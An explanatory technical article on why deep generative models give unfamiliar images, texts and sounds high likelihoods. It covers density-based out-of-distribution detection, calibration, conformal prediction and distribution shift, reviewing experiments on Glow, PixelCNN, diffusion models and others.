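# Overconfident deep generative models and calibrated prediction regions under distribution shift

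## Likelihood, confidence and prediction regions

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the probability distribution behind a collection of data, such as photographs or recordings. It can produce new examples, and many designs can also compute the distribution's density at a given example. A predictive model takes an input and computes probabilities for an outcome, such as the object in a photograph or tomorrow's electricity demand. Both kinds of model output numbers that look like measures of certainty, but these can be badly wrong for data unlike the training data. Conformal prediction, a proposed remedy, is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible outcomes that contains the truth at a chosen rate. This guarantee requires new data to resemble the data used to choose the set's size, yet people want a guarantee in large part because new data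 may be unfamiliar.

### What a generative model learns

Suppose the training data are $N$ images, each a long list $x$ of pixel values, and each an independent draw from an unknown distribution $p^*(x)$. The model supplies a family of densities $p(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Maximum likelihood training searches for the weights that make the average of $\log p(x;\theta)$ over the training images as high as possible. The usual justification, which Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, set out, starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the true one:

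$$\mathrm{KL} = \int p^*(x)\log p^*(x)\,dx \;-\; \int p^*(x)\log p(x;\theta)\,dx$$

The first integral does not involve $\theta$, so training cannot change it. The second is the expected log-likelihood, which we estimate with the average log-likelihood over the training images. Raising that average therefore lowers the divergence.

The average log-likelihood includes only real data. A tiny density where data occur therefore lowers it sharply, while density where no data occur lowers it only indirectly, because the total probability must equal one. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, illustrated this by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data from a mixture of several. The maximum likelihood fit avoided very small densities at every data point, but in doing so put a lot of probability where there were no data.

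The value $p(x)$ is a density, and a density is not a probability. To get a probability one has to integrate the density over a region $\Omega$:

$$P(\Omega) = \int_\Omega p(x)\,dx$$

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, which has density 1 throughout that interval. Doubling the number spreads the same total probability over an interval twice as long, so the density falls to 1/2. Dividing the original number by 10 raises the density to 10, which is larger than any probability can be. Both operations change only the number's scale, not its randomness. Researchers nevertheless call $\log p(x)$ the log-likelihood of $x$, even when $x$ comes from a source quite unlike the training data.

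### Model families

A normalizing flow maps data to simple noise, usually a standard Gaussian, through a chain of steps that one can run backwards. Running the chain backwards from fresh noise produces a new example. Running it forwards gives an exact density, by the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $f$ is the map from data to noise and $p_Z$ is the density of the noise. The first term measures how high the noise density is at $f(x)$. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much the map stretches or compresses space around $x$, as the factor of 1/2 did for the doubled interval. For an arbitrary network the determinant would take a lot of computation, so designers restrict the steps that make up $f$. An affine coupling layer, for instance, copies half of the values unchanged and feeds them to a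 network whose outputs scale and shift the other half. The step can be undone because the scale and shift can be recomputed from the copied half, and its determinant is the product of the scaling factors.

Autoregressive models use the chain rule of probability instead. They put the values of an image in a fixed order and predict each from the ones before it, so that $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. The likelihood is again exact, but sampling is slow because the model generates one value at a time.

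A variational autoencoder assumes that each image is generated from a short hidden code. A decoder network turns codes into images, and an encoder network estimates which codes could have produced a given image. Computing an image's density would require integrating over every possible code, which is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

Diffusion models use a network trained to reverse a process that adds noise to data in small steps until only noise is left. Their likelihoods come from a bound like the autoencoder's, or from a deterministic version of the reverse process that behaves much like a flow. Generative adversarial networks produce samples but no usable density, so they play little part in what follows.

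### Bits per dimension

The log-likelihood of an image grows with the number of values in it, so papers usually report an average per value. Bits per dimension is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of input values $D$:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so $D = 3{,}072$. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and measured an average of 3.464 bits per dimension on test photographs, or about 10,641 bits per image. Stored uncompressed, at eight bits per colour value, each image takes 24,576 bits.

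*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced an influential autoregressive image model, interprets bits per dimension as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. For models that output densities, researchers make this interpretation valid by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel value before training. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and without the noise a continuous density could reach any height by forming narrow spikes on those numbers. Theis and colleagues showed that the average log-density of the noisy images is a lower bound on the average log-probability of the original ones.

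A gap of only 0.1 bits per dimension on a CIFAR-10 image amounts to 307 bits, or a factor of roughly $10^{92}$ in density. For the same reason, a good average likelihood is weak evidence of other abilities, such as generating good samples. Theis and colleagues considered a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Its log-likelihood is lower than the excellent model's by at most $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, which is about 0.002 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

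### Familiar inputs and confident predictions

Two different objects go by the name of a model's "probability", and much confusion comes from running them together. The density of the input, $p(x)$, is supposed to measure whether the input is familiar. The predictive distribution, $p(y \mid x)$, gives probabilities for the outcome $y$ once the input is known. They are the two factors of the joint distribution:

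$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

An image classifier learns only $p(y \mid x)$. Its probabilities must sum to one over a fixed list of labels, so a classifier of handwritten digits divides all of its probability among the ten digits even when the input is a photograph of a shoe. It does not measure how common such inputs were in training.

How typical an input is does not determine how certain its label is. A smudged digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may be typical of a postal archive, in which case a good model has a high $p(x)$ and an evenly split $p(y \mid x)$. A neat 7 in green ink on purple paper may be unlike anything in the archive and still be obviously a 7. The two quantities can also be wrong in different ways. A density model can assign a high density to an input unlike its training data, and a classifier can put 99% probability on the wrong label. Nalisnick and colleagues cite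 an example of the classifier error, in which merely rotating a handwritten digit led a network to predict another digit with high confidence.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If it rains on about 90% of the days that a forecaster gave a 90% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 70% of them, the forecasts were overconfident, meaning that they expressed more certainty than their accuracy supports. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts are little help in deciding whether to take an umbrella that day.

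A prediction region expresses uncertainty as a set of outcomes. For a number such as a house price the region is typically an interval; for a classifier it is a set of labels, perhaps "4 or 9". Its coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write the usual aim as

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

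where $C(X)$ is the region for input $X$ and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user will tolerate, so that $\alpha = 0.1$ asks for a nominal coverage of 90%. A region that always includes every label meets the target trivially, and for that reason size matters as well: a large region signals high uncertainty.

The probability in this formula is marginal coverage, an average over all inputs. Suppose a medical test's prediction regions contain the true value for 95% of adults and 70% of children. If 80% of patients are adults, marginal coverage is 90%, even though coverage for children is only 70%. Conditional coverage is a much stronger condition because it requires 90% coverage at each input.

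Conformal prediction aims at marginal coverage, and sets the size of the region from the model's errors on a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training. As Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, the guarantee holds even when the model fits the data extremely badly, though the regions may then be very large. The guarantee does require the calibration data and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

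### When the data change

Distribution shift breaks that condition. It is any difference between the distribution of the training or calibration data and that of the data encountered in use. An out-of-distribution input is a single input from a different distribution than the training data, such as a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe. The standard classification of shifts is based on which factor changes when the joint distribution is written as $p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$ or $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$.

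Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

Under label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. During flu season, a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu, but a typical flu patient has the same symptoms as in summer. A model tuned in summer will then underestimate the probability that a patient with a cough has flu. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as label shift. This is a more severe problem because a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot output the correct label.

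Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. For example, when interest rates jump, borrowers default more often than last year's borrowers with the same income and debts. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, calls this perhaps the hardest of these shifts to adapt to, because $p(y \mid x)$ is what a supervised model estimates. In the pure case, $p(x)$ does not change, so only new outcomes, not the inputs, can reveal the shift.

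Real shifts seldom change only the inputs. Hodge and colleagues list a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom among the causes of covariate shift, since the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ. But the correct lane on an empty road also differs, so the right output changes for much the same view.

Two quantities describe the size of a shift. The density ratio is an input's probability density in use divided by its density in the calibration data. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose 10% of the calibration photographs and 50% of the photographs in use were taken at night, and nothing else differs. The density ratio is then 5 for a night photograph and about 0.56 for a day photograph, and the total variation distance is 0.4.

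### Refusing to predict

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed the difficulty, in industrial applications, of demonstrating that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error, studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, and demonstrated a quantitative measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines.

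Later authors took from this work the proposal to train a density model alongside the predictor and refuse a prediction wherever $p(x)$ falls below a threshold. One might set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary held-out inputs fall below it, and pass those cases to a person. The reasoning is that the predictor had few training examples to learn from in regions of low density. Refusing when $p(y \mid x)$ is evenly split is a different rule, which would reject the smudged digit but accept the rotated one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that may abstain, describes density models as well suited to rejecting novel inputs, in a component separate from the predictor. Researchers commonly score such a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one; guessing scores 0.5.

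The proposal needs the learned density to be low on unfamiliar inputs, but maximum likelihood training doesn't test this because it uses only familiar ones. The assumption is at least plausible for a handful of sensor readings, and deep generative models seemed to extend it to images. Panellists at a 2017 meeting on Bayesian inference recommended the approach. A year later, Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

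## High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick and colleagues wanted to know whether a deep generative model could screen a classifier's inputs. They trained Glow on one collection of images and computed the likelihood it assigned to images of the same size from another. In the first comparison, they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. In the second, they trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their Glow was small enough for a single graphics processor but remained competitive, with 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 against 3.35 for the original.

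| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |

Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so in both comparisons the unfamiliar images scored better than the training images. An average house number from SVHN would compress to 7,339 bits, against 10,641 for a CIFAR-10 test image. The gap of about 3,300 bits is 1.075 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image, or a factor of roughly $10^{994}$ in density. Plots of the individual likelihoods show the whole SVHN distribution lying towards higher values, which rules out a few extreme images distorting the averages.

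A Glow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. The CIFAR-10 model did worse on these images by about 1,020 bits per image. This gap reflects the models' different training data, but it appears only when both models score the same image. The proposal to refuse low-density inputs uses one model and compares its scores across different images.

### Testing other causes

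Nalisnick and colleagues also saw the effect in Real NVP, an earlier normalizing flow, and for both pairs of datasets in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. It also appeared when they trained Glow on other data. Glow trained on CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to portraits. Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet's own images, though the difference was modest for the two CIFAR collections.

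Swapping the training and test datasets removes the effect. A model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, and a model trained on MNIST gives clothing a lower likelihood than digits. An engineer who tested a house-number detector on CIFAR-10 photographs would therefore conclude that it worked.

The CIFAR-10 model gave a uniformly grey image a score of 0.589 bits per dimension, which is a higher likelihood than it gave any of the photograph collections. Random pixels scored 15.773, almost twice the eight bits per value that uncompressed storage takes. Ordinary photographs fall between these extremes, so the model's density is high for only some kinds of images outside the training data.

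Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glow models from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, since such ensembles can make classifiers less overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The averaged likelihoods showed nearly the same gap.

Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted the two terms of Glow's log-likelihood separately. The latent term, the log-density of the corresponding noise, was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. To find out whether the volume term was the cause, they trained a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them, so the volume term is the same for every image. House numbers still had the higher likelihood, so the latent term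 alone can produce the effect.

### Which images score too high

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently reported the same behaviour in Glow. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.075 for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10, so a random house number had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image in more than 92% of pairs. But the AUROC was 0.756 for CelebA and 0.938 for shrunken ImageNet images. For upside-down CIFAR-10 images it was 0.506, barely better than guessing.

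Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) ran a wider comparison in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++, a refined PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10 and measured how well low likelihood separated images in other datasets from the training images.

| Images | AUROC, Glow | AUROC, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 0.006 |
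| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 0.564 | 0.506 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.624 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 0.646 | 0.643 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.642 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The detector gets drawings, digits and blank images almost entirely wrong, and noise entirely right. It is weak on traffic signs and faces. Glow's 0.609 on traffic signs is not much above its 0.564 on held-out CIFAR-10 images, which a detector should accept. Reversing the score would catch the digits but accept noise as the most familiar input. Serrà and colleagues attribute the pattern to image complexity, since the collections with the highest likelihoods are also the simplest.

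### A flaw in the SVHN benchmark

SVHN's official training and test sets appear to follow different distributions, which bears on these numbers. Researchers usually assume that the 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images are random draws from one distribution. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, checked this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the means and covariances of the features a pretrained classifier computes for two sets of images. Similar sets have a small distance. Two separate samples of 10,000 SVHN training images had a distance of 3.3, but a training sample and a test sample had a distance of 16.7. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

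The test images seem to cover the same kinds of picture as the training images but to include more of the easy ones. This makes little difference to classifiers. Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers on the official split and on a reshuffled one and measured similar losses, which may explain why the problem went unnoticed for so long. The effect on likelihoods is much larger, and a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder trained on the official training images both gave the test images higher likelihoods than the training images. One would normally expect the training images to have slightly higher likelihoods, and they did after Xiao and colleagues pooled all the images and split them again at random.

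Nalisnick and colleagues used SVHN's test images, so part of their 1.075-bit gap probably comes from this mismatch. The size of that part is unclear because Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the CIFAR-10 comparison with the new split. The mismatch also makes the 2.057 bits of the model trained on SVHN look better than it should. But it can't explain the whole effect, because MNIST digits and single-colour images also receive inflated likelihoods in tests that don't involve SVHN. A detector trained on animals and vehicles also ought to reject house numbers, even easy ones.

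### Simple images across model families

Newer designs still have this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that the Diffusion Transformer, a type of image generator, failed catastrophically to detect unfamiliar inputs in a 2025 test. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) still calls likelihoods "notoriously unreliable" for this purpose.

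*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) suggests that the comparison of CIFAR-10 with SVHN is the most visible case of a broader pattern. Lu and colleagues examined how models rank the images within one dataset. Their models included Glow, PixelCNN++, a diffusion model and iGPT, an autoregressive model built like a language model. They also included I-JEPA and DINOv2, two networks that learn to summarise images as lists of features and do not output a density. For these two, they built a substitute score by analogy with a flow, adding a simple reference density for the features to a volume term for how much the network stretches or compresses space around the image. Such a score need not be a proper density, so they compared only rankings.

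When the CIFAR-10 test images were sorted from high to low density, pictures with smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas came at the top, and cluttered, textured ones at the bottom. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 between the diffusion model and PixelCNN++, and 0.75 between iGPT and either of them. I-JEPA correlated 0.46 with the diffusion model and 0.49 with iGPT. The rankings also correlated with image simplicity, measured crudely by JPEG file size, at 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for the diffusion model, 0.73 for iGPT and 0.58 for I-JEPA.

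Plain photographs might really have a higher density in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, so a correlation of this kind is not in itself an error. Lu and colleagues therefore removed the plain photographs and retrained three models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex ones, and then on the single image with the lowest density. This image was the same for all three original models. The table shows how the resulting rankings of the test images correlate with those of the fully trained models. Each pair of numbers comes from two points during training.

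| Model | Most complex 10% | One image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Glow | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.48 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.02 |

A Glow model trained on one busy image still gave its highest densities to plain, unseen images, so these densities are hard to interpret as a record of what was common in training. Part of the ordering is built into Glow's architecture, since even the untrained network has a correlation of 0.48, whereas in iGPT the ordering appears only with training. PixelCNN++ is the exception in the one-image case. It seems to rank images by their superficial resemblance to the training image in colour and texture, which is arguably closer to what a test of familiarity should measure.

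DINOv2 is another exception. On CIFAR-10, its ranking correlated at −0.05 with the diffusion model's, −0.07 with PixelCNN++'s and −0.02 with iGPT's, but at 0.42 with I-JEPA's. Lu and colleagues suspect the cause is that CIFAR-10's tiny images had to be enlarged to the much higher resolution DINOv2 needs. This can be only part of the explanation, because I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged images and kept the usual order. On ImageNet photographs, which don't need enlarging, DINOv2 followed the usual order too, and the three models' rankings correlated at 0.54 to 0.57 with one another and at 0.51 to 0.66 with JPEG size.

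Lu and colleagues also tried a correction in the style of Serrà and colleagues, who offset the likelihood by the size of the compressed image. The corrected Glow score still had a correlation of 0.98 with PixelCNN++ and 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. Lu and colleagues conclude that a correction can improve detection and yet leave the underlying order intact. I would not lean on this

 result too heavily, for two reasons. Serrà and colleagues used lossless compression, whereas JPEG discards fine detail. And Lu and colleagues define their JPEG measure so that larger values mean simpler images. If they simply added it to the log-likelihood, as the label "Glow+JPEG complexity" suggests, it would strengthen the preference for simple images instead of offsetting it.

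In their last experiment, adding faint random noise to SVHN's house numbers lowered the images' likelihood under Glow below that of CIFAR-10. The paper gives the noise a variance of 0.0064, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, but the reported change in the images' overall variance, from 0.05023 to 0.05027, fits only if 0.0064 is the standard deviation. That is less than two of the 256 brightness levels, but noise of this size takes at least 2.7 bits per value to encode, more than the 2.389 bits that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for clean house numbers. The high likelihood therefore depends much more on smoothness at the finest scale than on the overall variance of the pixels, which Nalisnick and colleagues had proposed as an explanation.

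### Text, sound and tables

Lu and colleagues extend their claim to language models in their introduction, but their experiments cover only images. Unlike the images in each comparison above, which have the same number of values, texts vary in length, and each additional word lowers a text's probability.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found this problem in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. They fine-tuned the language models Llama 2 and Mistral on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups, and used the likelihood to detect sentences from film reviews. The AUROC was about 0.008, lower than the 0.083 that Serrà and colleagues measured for SVHN. Zhang and colleagues attributed the result to length, since the posts are much longer than the review sentences. Against IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, the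 AUROC was about 0.76. In three collections of short requests to digital assistants, where familiar and unfamiliar texts are more alike in form, it was between 0.82 and 0.97.

Perplexity, a measure of average surprise per word, removes the direct effect of length. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found that this does not solve the problem for models that summarise or translate, whose likelihoods are untrustworthy on unfamiliar inputs. One summariser, trained on BBC articles, often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared language-model density with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of English datasets. Density was better than confidence at detecting changes in the texts' background, such as their style, but worse at detecting changes in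 their meaning.

In sound, the likelihood tends to be uninformative rather than reversed. Frank and Ilse (2020), in *Problems using deep generative models for probabilistic audio source separation*, trained separate models on the drums, bass, vocals and remaining instruments of 100 songs. Each model gave similarly high likelihoods to all four. With artificial waveforms, one of their two model types distinguished the sources, but three of the four models of that type also gave a high likelihood to complete silence, much as Glow does to a blank image. Dohi, Endo and colleagues (2021), in *Flow-based Self-supervised Density Estimation for Anomalous Sound Detection*, used flows to detect faults in 23 machines from their sound. Plain likelihood reached an average AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, depending on the flow. Glow's worst result was 0.496, on a fan.

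Tabular data is the most favourable case. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a simple flow on all 47 tabular datasets of a standard benchmark. Its average AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of all the methods. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where it scored 0.465 and most of the 13 rival methods also scored below 0.5. Kim and colleagues chose the settings of the flow and its rivals to maximise each method's average score on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies that a real user may not have.

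The flow also beat the other deep methods on nine of ten datasets of features that pretrained networks had extracted from images and texts. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from raw images to weaker correlations between the features and to lower dimension, as most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. Lower dimension alone did not make the detector work on images. When they reduced images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC of a flow trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against SVHN rose from 0.08 to 0.35, still worse than guessing.

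## Why high density does not mean familiar

Likelihood still failed to identify unfamiliar images after their dimension was reduced, so at least part of the cause must lie in what images look like and what models learn from them. Proposed explanations range from the spread of pixel values to the meaning of a density. They are mostly compatible, and some depend on one another.

### Equal means, unequal spread

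Suppose a model of a single number is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, fitted to data with that mean and variance. On new data with mean 0 and variance $v$, its average log-density is

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{v}{2s^2}$$

which rises as $v$ falls. Any data bunched more tightly around the same mean therefore score better than the data used for fitting, and a column of zeros scores best of all.

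Nalisnick and colleagues extended this reasoning to images. They approximated the log-density around a point $x_0$ by its value, slope and curvature there:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top(x-x_0) + \tfrac12 (x-x_0)^\top H\,(x-x_0)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $x_0$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Now average both sides over the unfamiliar distribution $q$, do the same for the training distribution $p^*$, and subtract. The constant cancels. If both distributions have mean $x_0$, the gradient term vanishes as well, which leaves

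$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\{H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so less spread than the training data means a higher expected log-likelihood.

For the constant-volume Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced this to a sum over the three colour channels:

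$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,\big(V_{q,c}-V_{p^*,c}\big)$$

$V$ is the variance of a channel added up over all 1,024 pixel positions, $\alpha_c$ depends on the network's weights, and $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of the noise. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the three totals are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The predicted advantage of SVHN is therefore

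$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big) \ge 0$$

Squares cannot be negative, so the formula gives the house numbers in SVHN a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, whatever the weights. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

This fits many of the earlier observations. A model trained on SVHN should give CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood, because the difference in variance then has the opposite sign. A uniformly grey image should score very high because it lies close to the mean. Ensembles and early stopping should not help, since they only change the weights. ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets compared, and the likelihoods under the ImageNet model follow the order of the variances. In a direct test, shrinking the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and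 SVHN images.

The formula assumes that the two collections have equal means, which is roughly right, since their means differ by less than 38 of the 256 brightness levels at every position. But it also ignores correlations between pixels and treats the shift in each coupling layer as a fixed number, although a network computes that shift from the rest of the image. With fixed shifts, the whole flow would be a linear map and its density a single Gaussian, which is a poor model of photographs.

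The formula gives the sign of the gap but not its size, which depends on the weights. A model with an independent Gaussian for each pixel value, matched to CIFAR-10's variances, would give SVHN a log-likelihood only about 0.13 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10's. The measured gap for the ordinary Glow was 1.075 bits per dimension.

Lu and colleagues reversed the ranking by adding faint noise that hardly changed the variances, and they conclude that a second-order expansion is far too coarse for real data. Their result refutes the per-channel formula, but it seems less decisive against the full trace, which weights the variation in each direction by the curvature of the log-density along it. Pixel noise adds variation at the finest scale, where smooth images have very little and the log-density probably curves most steeply.

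In an ordinary Glow, the volume term varies between images and almost entirely determines their ranking by log-likelihood. Across CIFAR-10 test images, Lu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.9975 between the log-likelihood and the volume term, against 0.588 between the log-likelihood and the latent term. A fuller explanation of why some images receive high density must therefore include what makes the volume term large.

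### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found an answer in the coupling layers. Write $x_a$ for the half of the values that a layer copies and $x_b$ for the half that it changes. The layer computes

$$y_b = \big(x_b + t(x_a)\big)\,e^{s(x_a)}$$

where a network produces the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$ from the copied half. The layer's volume term is the sum of the $s$ values, so training rewards large ones. But a large $s$ also pushes $y_b$ away from zero, where the density of the noise is low. The layer can afford a large $s$ only when $x_b + t(x_a)$ is close to zero, that is, when $-t(x_a)$ is an accurate prediction of $x_b$.

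A simplified case shows how prediction accuracy affects likelihood. Suppose a single layer maps its input directly to standard Gaussian noise, and its prediction errors have typical size $d$. Apart from a constant, each value the layer changes contributes $s - \tfrac12 d^2 e^{2s}$ to the log-likelihood. This contribution is highest at $s = -\log d$, where it equals $-\log d - \tfrac12$, so halving the errors adds exactly one bit per value. By this rough estimate, the gap of 1.075 bits corresponds to prediction errors on house numbers a little under half as large as those on CIFAR-10 photographs.

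A flow can predict the pixels of images unlike any in its training data by learning that a pixel resembles its neighbours, which holds for clothes, faces and house numbers alike. This is the easiest rule for Real NVP to learn because some of its layers split the image in a checkerboard pattern, so every pixel to be predicted is next to pixels that the layer copies unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the outputs of a small Real NVP trained on FashionMNIST and found that it also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well. The layers' scale factors, which increase the density as they grow, were largest in backgrounds and big patches of one colour. This explains why plain images get the highest densities.

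Kirichenko and colleagues also found a less obvious mechanism, co-adaptation, in which one layer of a flow encodes information that a later layer uses. In a three-layer flow, they replaced the checkerboard with a split into top and bottom halves, so that neighbouring pixels could no longer help much. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly and hardly seemed to change it, but the second and third layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothing could not work out the top of a digit from its bottom alone, but the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that co-adaptation also happens with the usual splits.

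Maximum likelihood training does not prevent a model from assigning high density to unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, any finite training set and any finite set of other images, there is a second density that matches the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the others. The construction keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images, which hold at most half of the probability, and moves the remaining probability into even smaller balls around the other images. Both densities give the training set the same likelihood, so the architecture and training procedure determine which one the model learns.

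A flow that fails in this way can still have learned something specific about its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues took a Real NVP trained on celebrity portraits, used it to map house numbers and CIFAR-10 images to noise, and replaced the part of the noise that corresponds to a central square of 10 by 10 pixels. When they mapped the result back to an image, a face appeared in the middle and the surroundings were almost intact. The flow can evidently produce faces, but its likelihood does not depend much on whether an image contains one.

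If local prediction is the cause, making it harder should help. In one design, each layer predicts a quarter of the image from another quarter, and information has to pass through several layers before it can return to where it started. With this design, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, but a flow trained on CelebA still scored portraits slightly below SVHN images. A second design adds a narrow bottleneck to the network inside each coupling layer, with as few as 10 values for FashionMNIST. It also ranked clothing above digits, and it improved the results for portraits, though not quite enough to rank them above SVHN.

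Flows have the capacity to assign different likelihoods to different datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained them to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the flows separated the two easily. But the separation did not generalize to other data. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

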